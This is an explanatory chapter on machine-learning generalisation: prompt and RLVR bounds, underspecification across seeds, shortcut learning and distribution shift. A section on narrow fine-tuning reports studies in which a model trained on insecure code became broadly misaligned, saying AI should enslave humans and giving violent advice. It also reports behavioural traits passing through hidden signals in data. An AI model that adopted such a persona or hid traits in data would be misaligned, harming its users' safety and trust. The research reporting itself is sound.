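A search for the highest training accuracy instead produced a long definition of hate speech. It was wrong on only 8.7% of the training comments but 14.1% of the test comments, and its bound was a vacuous 163%. The prompt with the smaller error bound also had the lower test error, though one task is weak evidence. Prompt bounds can be much tighter with more data. Madras and colleagues cite a 2023 result on image classification in which the bounds were often within a few percentage points of the test error.

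### Guarantees for models trained with checkable rewards

Many language models learn to solve problems through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes answers, a program checks them (for instance, by running the code), and training makes the model more likely to write answers that pass. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) derived guarantees for this kind of training in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*.

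The model chooses its words partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. To handle this, Zhu and colleagues treat the random numbers that determine these choices as a second input. The problem and the random numbers together determine the answer, so the argument about description length applies.

They also needed a very short description of what the model had learned. They first trained a *teacher*, a version of Qwen3.5-4B, with ordinary LoRA. Then they trained a *student*, which started from the same base model but had far fewer adjustable numbers, to imitate the teacher on answers the student wrote itself. Finally, they rounded each of the student's adjustable numbers to one of five values. The bound grows with the length of the student's final description but not the teacher's, so the teacher could be as complicated as they liked.

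Zhu and colleagues give a lower bound, with 95% confidence, on the student's expected accuracy on new problems from the same source. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries, the bound was within 6–11% of the student's measured accuracy and exceeded the base model's accuracy by 9–51%. The bounds are this tight largely because the training sets contained between about 439,000 and 2.5 million problems. The guarantee doesn't cover the teacher, and the student kept only 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. Zhu and colleagues note that nobody has shown that much larger models can be compressed this far without losing accuracy.

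Neither this bound nor the one for prompts includes a penalty for the original language model. Omitting it is valid only if the model was fixed independently of the examples used in the bound. If the examples had leaked into its training data, as published test questions often do, its weights could already contain some of the answers, and the bound would not account for this.

### Do networks prefer simple functions?

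None of these bounds explains why gradient descent finds good functions among the many that fit. A popular answer is that it tends to find simple ones. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes this as a *soft inductive bias*, meaning that the class is large enough to fit anything, but the learner is biased towards simpler functions among those that fit equally well.

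Wilson illustrates the idea with polynomials. A polynomial with powers up to x¹⁵ can fit very irregular data, but if the learner penalises higher powers more heavily, it will still return a straight line when the points lie on one. On three test problems, with different amounts of data, the penalised polynomials did at least as well as polynomials limited to x² and unpenalised ones with powers up to x¹⁵. Wilson also reproduced the noisy-label results on CIFAR-10 with a Gaussian process, a much older method than modern deep networks, and concludes that description-length and PAC-Bayes bounds already account for these results. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) gives further evidence that larger networks don't necessarily compute more complex functions on new inputs.

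How well this explanation works depends on what "simple" means. One candidate is having small weights, which fits the double-descent experiments well. But Zhang and colleagues found a case where larger weights went with lower test error. A method that picks the smallest weights fitting all the MNIST training labels had a test error of 1.2%. When they preprocessed the images, the size of the weights rose from about 220 to 390, but the test error fell to 0.6%.

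In the classical theory, a theorem connects the simplicity of a *class* of classifiers with a small gap between training error and true error. The newer explanations appeal to properties of a *single* classifier, such as small weights or a short description. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) raise the more general objection that no theorem connects these properties with success on new inputs, so calling them "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like an established principle.

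The description-length bound gives a smaller gap to a classifier with a shorter description, but it isn't the missing theorem, because it is really about small classes. Like the earlier bound for finite classes, it depends on how many rules there are, not on whether anyone would call them simple. At most 2ᵏ classifiers can have code words of k bits, and a code that gave the short code words to rules about "edisonous" mushrooms would be just as valid.

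Defenders of simplicity can reply that the choice of language matters little with enough data, but it can still matter with 50,000 examples. A program that translates one programming language into another has a fixed length, so changing the language adds at most that many bits to any description. With 50,000 examples, a 10,000-bit translator could raise the gap from almost nothing to 26 points.

The simplicity explanation still needs support for two factual claims, both relative to a language chosen beforehand. The first is that the labels people care about have short descriptions, and the second is that gradient descent tends to find functions with short descriptions. Goldblum and colleagues ran compression experiments that support the first claim for the data sets they tried, and they also found that neural networks are biased toward simple functions. The short descriptions behind the tightest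 bounds are weaker evidence for the second claim, because researchers got them by forcing the networks to be compressible.

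## Finding where equally accurate classifiers disagree

Suppose the collector also records the colour of each cap, and in her wood the foul-smelling mushrooms are exactly the ones with red caps. The rules "poisonous when the smell is foul" and "poisonous when the cap is red" then classify every mushroom there the same way. If one is in the version space, so is the other. Their true errors in the wood are equal, so neither a larger sample nor a held-out set from the same wood can separate them. In a second wood, where some red-capped mushrooms have no smell, the rules disagree on those mushrooms.

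A held-out set can fail to distinguish a rule based on colour from one based on smell even when the two features don't coincide perfectly. If the rules disagree on one mushroom in 1,000, a set of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no such mushroom. If it contains one, that mushroom changes a rule's measured error by only 0.1 percentage points.

A training pipeline includes the data, the type of model and the training method. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a pipeline *underspecified* if it can return many classifiers with about the same held-out error. This becomes a problem when those classifiers behave differently on inputs that the held-out set doesn't represent.

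A misleading feature sometimes improves predictions on the training distribution. For example, doctors had drawn ink around skin lesions they judged cancerous, and a classifier that Winkler and colleagues examined in 2019 relied heavily on the ink. Any learner that minimises error on such photographs should use the ink, so every training run should produce a classifier with the same defect. In an underspecified pipeline, however, a classifier that ignores the misleading feature would score just as well, and whether training produces that classifier may depend on chance.

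D'Amour and colleagues give an example from epidemiology. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. If infections grow by 0.2 per day, D = 2 with β = 0.7 fits the counts, and so does D = 10 with β = 0.3. In the standard model, the first epidemic peaks with 4.5% of the population infected at once and the second with 30%. In the researchers' simulation, the fit that training returned depended on the starting value of D.

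### Changing only the random seed

A *random seed* is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same pipeline many times with different seeds and checked that the held-out scores were nearly equal. They then ran *stress tests*, which use inputs chosen to reveal a particular behaviour. The table gives some of their results. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, and BiT is a large image network already trained on 300 million photographs.

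| Pipeline | Runs | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, classifying photographs | 50 | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated photographs: 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| BiT, classifying photographs | 30 | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Changed contrast: 46.2% correct, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| BERT, rating the similarity of sentences | 100 | Correlation with human ratings: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with job statistics: 0.3 to 0.7 |
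| BERT, working out what a pronoun refers to | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation with job statistics: 0.26 to 0.51 |

The pixelated test has 50,000 photographs, so sampling error from the test images would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points, which is too small to explain the differences between the classifiers.

The researchers used the job statistics to test for gender stereotypes. For each profession, they measured how much more similar BERT rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking". They then compared these differences with the share of women in each profession in the United States. Some runs followed the statistics much more closely than others, but this had little to do with their accuracy on the ordinary test. A run could therefore predict accurately without a strong stereotype, and choosing the run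 with the best held-out score would not reliably have avoided one.

The medical results are similar, though some are weaker. Ten classifiers of eye disease varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test, and the smaller number of photographs doesn't easily explain the difference. Ten classifiers of skin conditions varied more on some skin types than on the whole test set, but for one of the two types with the largest variation, the increase could be due to chance. D'Amour and colleagues also built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic data, each using different variants to represent groups of closely correlated ones. All did about equally well on British patients, but their scores varied far more on non-British patients, and the predictors' rankings on the two groups had a correlation of only 0.135.

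### A hundred runs and one shortcut

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) examined one such difference in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started with the same pretrained weights and saw the same examples, differing only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifying layer. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences.

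The researchers then tested the classifiers on sentences constructed to require some grammar. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On examples with the subject and object swapped like this, the classifiers' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, while guessing would give 50%.

*Shortcut learning* means relying on a feature that predicts the labels in the training data but isn't the one the designer intended. In this data set, when one sentence follows from another, the two tend to share many words, so a classifier can do well by answering "follows" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. This shortcut gives the wrong answer for every swapped pair. It gives the right answer for pairs like "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", and every copy scored at least 99% on such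 pairs. A copy that also scores 0% on the swapped pairs is behaving as it would if it used the shortcut.

McCoy and colleagues suspected that training could arrive at many different sets of weights that fit the examples equally well, and later work supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the copies that used grammar and those that used the shortcut lie in separate low-error regions of the space of possible weights. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with five versions of BERT that differed in their pretraining seed, and found that this seed also affected the results on constructed sentences. So a pretrained model may already tend towards one rule or another when somebody downloads it.

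### A procedure for finding the rival rules

The collector can look for rival rules before they cause trouble, mostly without new labels.

1. She trains ten or more classifiers on the same examples with different seeds and checks that their held-out errors are about equal.
2. She runs them all on unlabelled mushrooms, including some from other woods, and picks out those on which the classifiers are most evenly divided.
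3. She looks for what these mushrooms have in common. If many are red caps without a smell, she can take one description and change only the colour. If this changes the answers of some classifiers and not others, they differ in how they use colour.
4. She gathers mushrooms on which the colour rule and the smell rule disagree, has the expert label them, and tests every classifier on them.

Ten runs may miss the colour rule. If training returns it in one run out of ten on average, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten runs returns it, and the collector needs 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%. D'Amour and colleagues describe their seed experiments as a conservative check, because changing the seed explores only some of the classifiers that fit. If every run uses colour, there is no disagreement to find. The collector can still guard against this by thinking of features that might mislead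 a classifier and testing for them directly.

Step 4 needs labels because we can't tell from unlabelled inputs which classifier is right. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a method that adjusts an image classifier to blurred photographs without any labels, by making its predictions more confident. Five runs with different seeds were almost equally confident in the end, but their accuracies ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the most confident predictions was only 34.6% accurate.

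Expert knowledge can also rule out some classifiers. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, used records of 85,432 patients to predict survival ten years after treatment for prostate cancer. A neural network and a set of decision trees gave differently shaped curves for predicted survival by cancer stage. Both sometimes predicted higher survival at a later stage with everything else held fixed, which clinicians considered implausible. The researchers asked clinicians which features should only ever raise, or only ever lower, the chance of survival. Retraining the decision trees with these constraints didn't measurably reduce accuracy on held-out patients, though this doesn't prove that the clinicians are right.

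### When disagreement estimates the true error

If two classifiers each have a true error of 10%, they can disagree on 0% to 20% of inputs, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* that the disagreement between two networks was often close to their error. That would let somebody estimate the error without labels.

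They trained networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. When two networks had different training photographs and different starting weights, the average error was 33.6% and the average disagreement 34.8%. When only the starting weights differed, the figures were 33.7% and 30.7%. The second pair of figures is surprisingly close, because one would expect networks trained on the same photographs to make mostly the same mistakes.

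Jiang and colleagues explain the match by *calibration*. The runs are calibrated on the group of mushrooms that 80% of training runs would call poisonous if 80% of that group really is poisonous. Two random runs disagree about a mushroom in the group with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. A random run is wrong about a poisonous one with probability 0.2 and about an edible one with probability 0.8. Because 80% of the group is poisonous, the average error is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32%. The same calculation works for any share of votes, so if the runs are calibrated on every such group, the average disagreement equals the average error.

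Without calibration, error and disagreement can differ widely. If all the mushrooms in the group were poisonous, the error would be 20%, and if only half were, it would be 50%. The disagreement would be 32% in either case.

To check calibration, the collector needs labels for the same kind of inputs whose error she wants to estimate, and she was hoping to avoid collecting those labels. Kirsch and Gal (2022) raise this objection in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge it. Kirsch and Gal also found that calibration gets worse as runs disagree more, even on inputs from the training distribution, so the estimate is least reliable when a warning would be most useful. Jiang and colleagues found that the estimate often worked when they trained on one style of picture and tested on another, but it failed for some combinations, such as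 training on photographs and testing on sketches.

Experiments described earlier in this section include cases where disagreement is much lower than error.

| Classifiers and inputs | Average disagreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary test sentences (McCoy and colleagues) | 6.9% | about 16% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet (D'Amour and colleagues) | 16.0% | 24.1% |
| BiT, ImageNet (D'Amour and colleagues) | 6.4% | 13.8% |
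| ResNet-50, objects in unusual settings (D'Amour and colleagues) | 50.9% | 74.1% |
| BiT, objects in unusual settings (D'Amour and colleagues) | 25.3% | 48.0% |

The gap arises because the classifiers share mistakes. All 100 copies of BERT gave the wrong answer on 526 of the 9,815 ordinary test examples. Some of those examples arguably have wrong labels, which also creates a gap, because runs that learn the correct rule agree with each other but not with those labels.

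Wherever two classifiers disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so even without calibration their average error is at least half their disagreement rate. If two runs disagree on 10% of mushrooms, their average error is at least 5%. Low disagreement doesn't guarantee low error, since two runs that never disagree can have any error rate.

### Whether one method really beats another

The spread between runs also affects claims that one training method is better than another. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, cite a comparison of two programs for finding names in text, with published scores of 90.94% and 91.21%. When Reimers and Gurevych trained both repeatedly with different seeds, the program with the lower published score generally did better. Coakley and Gundersen also ran 186 experiments 100 times each. Forecasting models had nearly three times as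 many unusually bad runs as image classifiers. Among the image classifiers, a good average score did not predict a small spread.

Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, calculated how variation between seeds affects comparisons of medical imaging methods. Suppose each method's score has a standard deviation of 1 point between seeds. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of at least 1.4 points (√2), however large the test set is. In their model, if one method leads by 1 point, the other still has a 24% chance of being really better. Bringing this chance below 5% requires a lead of more than about 2.3 points with unlimited test data, and a larger lead with a realistic test set.

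These figures may be too pessimistic, because part of the spread between seeds comes from the test set. Each run gets a few borderline cases right by luck, and in a small test set those cases noticeably change the score. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) separated this effect from real differences between runs by fine-tuning BERT 1,000 times on one task. For the smaller version of BERT, the standard deviation was 0.80 points on the test set, but only an estimated 0.21 points on the distribution the test set came from. For the larger version, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so almost all of its spread reflected real differences. Sanchez and colleagues took their 1 point from studies with 16 to 188 test cases and added it to the sampling error, so they may have counted some noise twice. They acknowledge that their estimates could be too high for large test sets.

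Variation between seeds can still be the larger source of error. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that scores on a 1,000-question test varied about twice as much between training runs as the sampling error would suggest. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tested similar variants of a tool for interpreting language models, using three training seeds. The same variant scored best with all three seeds on only nine of 34 measures. When the tools differed more, one seed was generally enough to compare them.

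A collector choosing between two finished classifiers can compare them directly on a held-out set from the wood where she'll use them, and it doesn't matter what other seeds would have produced. If she wants to tell other collectors that one training method is better, she needs several runs of each method with different seeds.

### Fine-tuning on a narrow task

A language model can answer questions on almost any subject, so testing it on one task doesn't examine most of its behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out programming tasks.

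The researchers also asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored the answers for harm and coherence. About 20% were *misaligned*, which here means harmful or hostile to people. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave violent advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. GPT-4.1, a newer model, gave them about 50% of the time after fine-tuning.

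At least two rules fit the 6,000 examples: "write insecure code" and "harm the user". Held-out programming tasks can't separate them, because both lead to insecure code. A control experiment helps, in which the researchers trained another model on the same code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. "Harm the user" no longer fits those examples well, and the model didn't become broadly misaligned. A model trained on secure code didn't either.

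Retraining with new seeds might not have exposed the problem. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that the broad rule is more stable than the narrow one and fits the training examples better. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the learning schedule and found no run that fitted the examples as well as the others but behaved clearly better on other questions. If most runs learn the broad rule, they will largely agree with each other, so comparing them with the model before fine-tuning is more useful.

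Other narrow data can have similar effects. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes models that took on a broad ideology after fine-tuning on one narrow stance. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained a model on number sequences written by a misaligned model. The new model could become misaligned too, even when the researchers had first removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Reading the training examples would probably not have revealed the problem.

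Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it in one model, using risky financial advice. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed to undo the misalignment and prevent it from returning. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, reports misaligned answers after fine-tuning on data with no malicious content, at rates of 5.88% for unusual aesthetic preferences and 4.52% for crude toilet-related ones. A rate of around 5% therefore doesn't show that malicious examples caused the misalignment. The 20% in GPT-4o is harder to dismiss this way, because the secure-code control used the same kind of task and didn't produce a similar effect.

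The cause is also in dispute. One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a "persona", a general pattern of bad behaviour that the model had already learned to represent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation. It identifies a small set of directions in the original model's internal activity. Suppressing them during fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding activity along those directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

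Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training examples. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how far 822 prompts were from the training data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that data tended to get more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the relationship is probably weaker for single prompts. When they instead instructed a model to play an evil character, harm showed no such relationship with distance. They also found that suppressing a direction taken from a model trained on insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice more misaligned.

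That last result is hard to reconcile with a single direction for bad behaviour, but it could fit a persona that involves several directions, if each data set strengthens only some of them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the data set also affects the kind of misalignment. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice tend to give harmful recommendations. The paper concludes that nobody can yet choose between the explanations, because researchers have tested them on different models and data.

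The two sides agree more about the importance of format. Li and colleagues changed the format of the training examples but not their content, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as code, and the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. Betley and colleagues changed the format of the test questions. Some of their models trained on insecure code seemed unaffected when answering in ordinary prose, but gave misaligned answers when prompted to answer with a line of Python.

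## Judging a classifier on inputs from a different source

The classifier from the first section that misclassifies only green-spored mushrooms has a true error of 1% in the wood, where 1% of mushrooms have green spores, but 40% in a meadow where 40% have them. A held-out set from the wood would not reveal the higher error in the meadow. The wood is the *source*, which supplies the labelled examples, and the meadow is the *target*, where someone will use the classifier. A difference between their distributions is a *distribution shift*.

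### How much the error can grow

If the expert would label every description the same way in both places, the error can only grow so much. Let D(x) be the probability of a description x in the source and D′(x) its probability in the target, and let R be the largest value of D′(x)/D(x). The target error is the sum of D′(x) over the descriptions that the classifier gets wrong. Each D′(x) is at most R × D(x), so

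target error ≤ R × source error.

If every green-spored description is 40 times as common in the meadow as in the wood, an error of 1% in the wood allows an error of 40% in the meadow, so the rule can't be improved in general. To guarantee an error of at most 5% in the meadow, the collector would need an error of at most 0.125% in the wood. For the conjunctions, that takes about 12,500 labelled examples instead of 312.

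The rule fails when the target contains inputs that never occur in the source, because D(x) is then zero and the ratio is infinite. If no green-spored mushrooms grow in the wood, a classifier can have a source error of zero and still misclassify 40% of the mushrooms in the meadow. Even when the ratio is finite, the collector has to estimate it from samples, and with 40 features, or with photographs, she will hardly ever see the same input in both places.

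If she does know the ratio, she can correct a held-out measurement by counting each held-out mushroom from the wood D′(x)/D(x) times, so a green-spored one counts 40 times and any other about 0.6 times. On average, the weighted error equals the target error. But 1,000 held-out mushrooms will include only about ten with green spores, and each of those that the classifier gets wrong adds four percentage points to the estimate. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes guarantees for learners that weight their examples this way. These guarantees get weaker as the two distributions differ more, and they assume that the labels don't change.

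### New inputs and new labels

*Covariate shift* means that the inputs have a new distribution but the labelling function stays the same. But the labelling function can also change. An edible species in the meadow may share all ten features with a poisonous species from the wood, or the meadow may have a different expert with different standards. The collector can detect new frequencies, but not new labels, by looking at unlabelled mushrooms.

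*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) starts with a bound that separates the two kinds of change. The target error is at most the source error, plus a term for the difference between the input distributions, plus the share of inputs on which the two labelling functions differ (measured on the source or the target, whichever gives the smaller share). For the middle term, we can use the largest difference between the probability of any set of inputs under the source and its probability under the target. Green-spored mushrooms make up 1% of the mushrooms in the wood and 40% of those in the meadow, so this term is 39 percentage points. The source error is 1%, so the bound is again 1% + 39% = 40%.

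Nobody can estimate that middle term reliably from samples of arbitrary distributions. With 40 features, two samples from the same wood may have no description in common. The set of descriptions in the first sample then covers all of that sample and none of the second, so identical distributions look completely different.

### A distance that unlabelled inputs can measure

Their main bound therefore ignores differences that the hypothesis class can't express. Take any two hypotheses in the class and compare how often they disagree in the source with how often they disagree in the target. The largest change in this rate, over all pairs, is half of what Ben-David and colleagues call the HΔH-divergence. For every hypothesis h in the class,

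target error of h ≤ source error of h + largest change in disagreement + λ.

Here λ is the error of the best single hypothesis on both distributions, with its source error and target error added together.

In the red-cap example from the previous section, the rules "poisonous when the smell is foul" and "poisonous when the cap is red" never disagree in the first wood. Suppose 30% of the mushrooms in the second wood have red caps and no smell, so the rules disagree on 30% of mushrooms there. If no other pair of one-feature rules changes by more, the middle term is 30 points. Suppose also that the smell rule is right about every mushroom in both woods, so λ is zero. The bound on the colour rule's target error is then 0 + 30 + 0 = 30%, which is its actual error. The smell rule gets the same 30% bound, although it makes no mistakes.

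The proof compares h with the best single hypothesis, h*.

1. In the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement in the target.
2. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement in the source plus the largest change.
3. In the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding everything up gives the bound, since the two errors of h* add up to λ.

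The collector can estimate the source error from labelled mushrooms in the first wood, and the middle term from unlabelled mushrooms in both. To estimate the middle term, the collector can train a classifier to tell which wood a mushroom came from. The candidate classifiers are the rules of the form "these two hypotheses disagree". The largest change equals one minus the sum of the best candidate's error rates on the two woods. In the example, the best candidate labels a mushroom "second wood" when smell and colour disagree. It misclassifies none of the mushrooms from the first wood and about 70% of those from the second, which gives 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

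The theorem's bound also includes an allowance for sampling error, which can be large. For conjunctions of ten features and δ = 0.01, it is 57 percentage points with 10,000 unlabelled mushrooms from each wood, and about 7 with a million from each.

She can't estimate λ without labels from the second wood. If half of the odourless red caps there were poisonous, for reasons that no single feature captures, the smell rule and the colour rule would each be wrong about 15% of mushrooms. λ would then be 15% instead of zero, even though the unlabelled mushrooms would look the same.

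If she has a few target labels, she can choose the hypothesis that minimises a weighted average of the two errors, with weight α on the target. Ben-David and colleagues show that this average differs from the target error by at most (1 − α) times the sum of the middle term and λ. With a middle term of 30 points, λ = 0 and α = 0.8, the difference is at most 6 points. A larger α lowers this bound, but makes the result depend more on which few target examples she happened to draw.

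### What no learner can work out

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no learner can, in general, avoid the last two terms of the bound if it has only labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs.

The red caps show why a small λ isn't enough. Suppose the second wood contains only red caps without a smell. If they are all edible, the smell rule is perfect in both woods, and if they are all poisonous, the colour rule is, so λ is zero in either case. The labelling function hasn't changed either, since the first wood had no such mushrooms to label. But the learner gets the same data in both cases, and its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

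A small distance isn't enough either. Suppose the collector measures cap widths to the nearest millimetre and uses threshold rules, such as "poisonous below 50 mm". Every width is odd in the first wood and even in the second, and every mushroom in the first wood is edible. If each wood has 100 equally common widths, alternating with those of the other wood, then the rate at which any two threshold rules disagree differs by at most one percentage point between the woods. But the learner again can't tell whether the even-width mushrooms are all edible or all poisonous. If they are poisonous, even the best threshold rule has error rates in the two woods that add up to 99%. The labelling function "poisonous when the width is even" is correct in both woods, so covariate shift holds here as well.

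So knowing that the labelling function is unchanged can't replace either of the other two conditions, a small distance and a small λ. If both of those hold, ordinary training on the source is enough. Weighting the source examples to resemble the target doesn't avoid the problem and can make things worse. Suppose that caps in the first wood range evenly from 0 to 10 cm, that those between 7 and 9 cm are edible, and that all others are poisonous. The best rule of the form "poisonous below t" has t = 7 and a 10% error. A second wood has only caps between 9 and 10 cm. Weighting makes the learner choose t = 10, which is perfect if those caps are poisonous in the second wood too. If they are edible there, the weighted rule misclassifies all of them, while the unweighted rule would have classified them all correctly.

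These constructions rely on inputs that the source lacks, but Ben-David, Luu and colleagues point out that giving those inputs a very small source probability changes little. In the later paper *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner make very strong assumptions about how source and target are related, and also assume that a small class contains a perfect hypothesis for the target. The number of examples needed still grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They find settings in which most of these examples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are often much easier to obtain.

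### What happens when the source really changes

The theorems don't determine how much accuracy classifiers lose in practice. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) collects ten data sets in which training and test data come from different hospitals, cameras, years, groups of people and so on. The table shows how classifiers trained in the ordinary way scored on six of them. Higher scores are better.

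| Task | What changes | Measure | Without the shift | With the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue images (Camelyon17) | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Naming animals in photographs (iWildCam) | Camera location | F1 score, averaged over species | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Finding wheat heads (GlobalWheat) | Region | Accuracy | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Land use in satellite images (FMoW) | Year and region | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
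| Spotting toxic comments (CivilComments) | Group mentioned | Accuracy for the worst group | 92.2% (average over all comments) | 56.0% |
| Completing code (Py150) | Software project | Accuracy on method and class names | 75.4% | 67.9% |

A classifier may score lower on inputs from a new source because those inputs are harder, rather than because of the shift. Wheat heads, for example, are harder to find where the plants grow densely. For the wheat and satellite data, Koh and colleagues compared two classifiers on images from the new source, one of which had been trained partly on other images from that source. That classifier did much better, so the images weren't too hard to learn.

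Koh and colleagues chose these data sets because accuracy fell, so the table doesn't show how often a change of source lowers accuracy. They left out others where it hardly fell, including one on recognising objects seen from a car in different places.

They also tried three training methods designed to cope with shifts. On eight of the ten data sets, ordinary training did at least as well as every one they tried. The large exception was the toxic comments data set, where one method raised accuracy for the worst group from 56% to 70%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, had similarly found that carefully run ordinary training matched the best specialised methods on seven image data sets. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), their work showed that most of the gains reported earlier came from inconsistent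 evaluation.

### When accuracy on old data predicts accuracy on new data

The bounds limit how far source and target accuracy can differ, but they don't predict any pattern within those limits. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 classifiers, from nearest-neighbour rules to large networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on the source data against its accuracy on the target data. For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. The line explained 99.0% of the variation between classifiers when the target photographs had artificial fog, and 98.4% when the target data were satellite images from later years.

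The lines are straight on a *probit* scale, which converts an accuracy into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. On this scale, the step from 98% to 99% is about eleven times as long as the one from 50% to 51%. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) fitted a line for the foggy photographs. It predicts that a classifier with 95% accuracy on clear photographs will get about 87% in fog, and that one with 85% will get about 74%.

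More training examples, longer training or different settings moved a classifier along the line but not off it. Where such a line holds, someone choosing a classifier for a new source can pick the one that does best on the old data. To predict how well it will do on the new source, she needs to know where the line is, which seems to require labels from that source.

Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate the line relating old accuracy to new accuracy without labels for the new inputs. They measured how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer on old and on new inputs. Whenever the accuracies lay on a line, so did these rates of agreement, and the two lines nearly coincided. A line fitted to the agreement rates can therefore be used to estimate a network's new accuracy from its old accuracy. For a network with 60% accuracy on the old satellite images, the estimated accuracy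 on new ones is 54.8% using the agreement line and 53.1% using the accuracy line. Across the shifts where the pattern held, the estimates were off by at most 2 percentage points on average.

This finding differs from the earlier one that two training runs disagree about as often as they err. It doesn't need calibration, and the networks can have different designs. But it seems to work only for neural networks, and models that start from the same heavily pretrained weights may be too similar for it to hold. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that fine-tuned copies of one such model reliably showed the pattern only when each copy was given a different random final layer.

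The impossibility results still apply. In the wood full of odourless red caps, how often two classifiers agree doesn't depend on whether those mushrooms are edible or poisonous, so no estimate based on agreement can be right in both cases. The method works on shifts where the labels happen to make agreement a good predictor of accuracy, as they do in many of the benchmarks.

### Where the line breaks

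The tumour data are the clearest exception. Miller and colleagues found that classifiers with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals ranged from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% on a new one. The differences remained after averaging ten runs of each type of classifier, so they weren't just due to the random seed. Baek and colleagues found that a line explained only 26% of the variation in accuracy and 23% of the variation in agreement. The second figure can be calculated without labels from the new hospital, so the agreement method at least gives a warning here.

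The relation can reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour usually matched their label, and made some of the training labels wrong. When the networks fitted all the labels, including the wrong ones, higher accuracy on the old distribution went with lower accuracy on digits where colour was less informative. The usual positive relation held when the labels were correct, or when training stopped before the networks had fitted the wrong ones.

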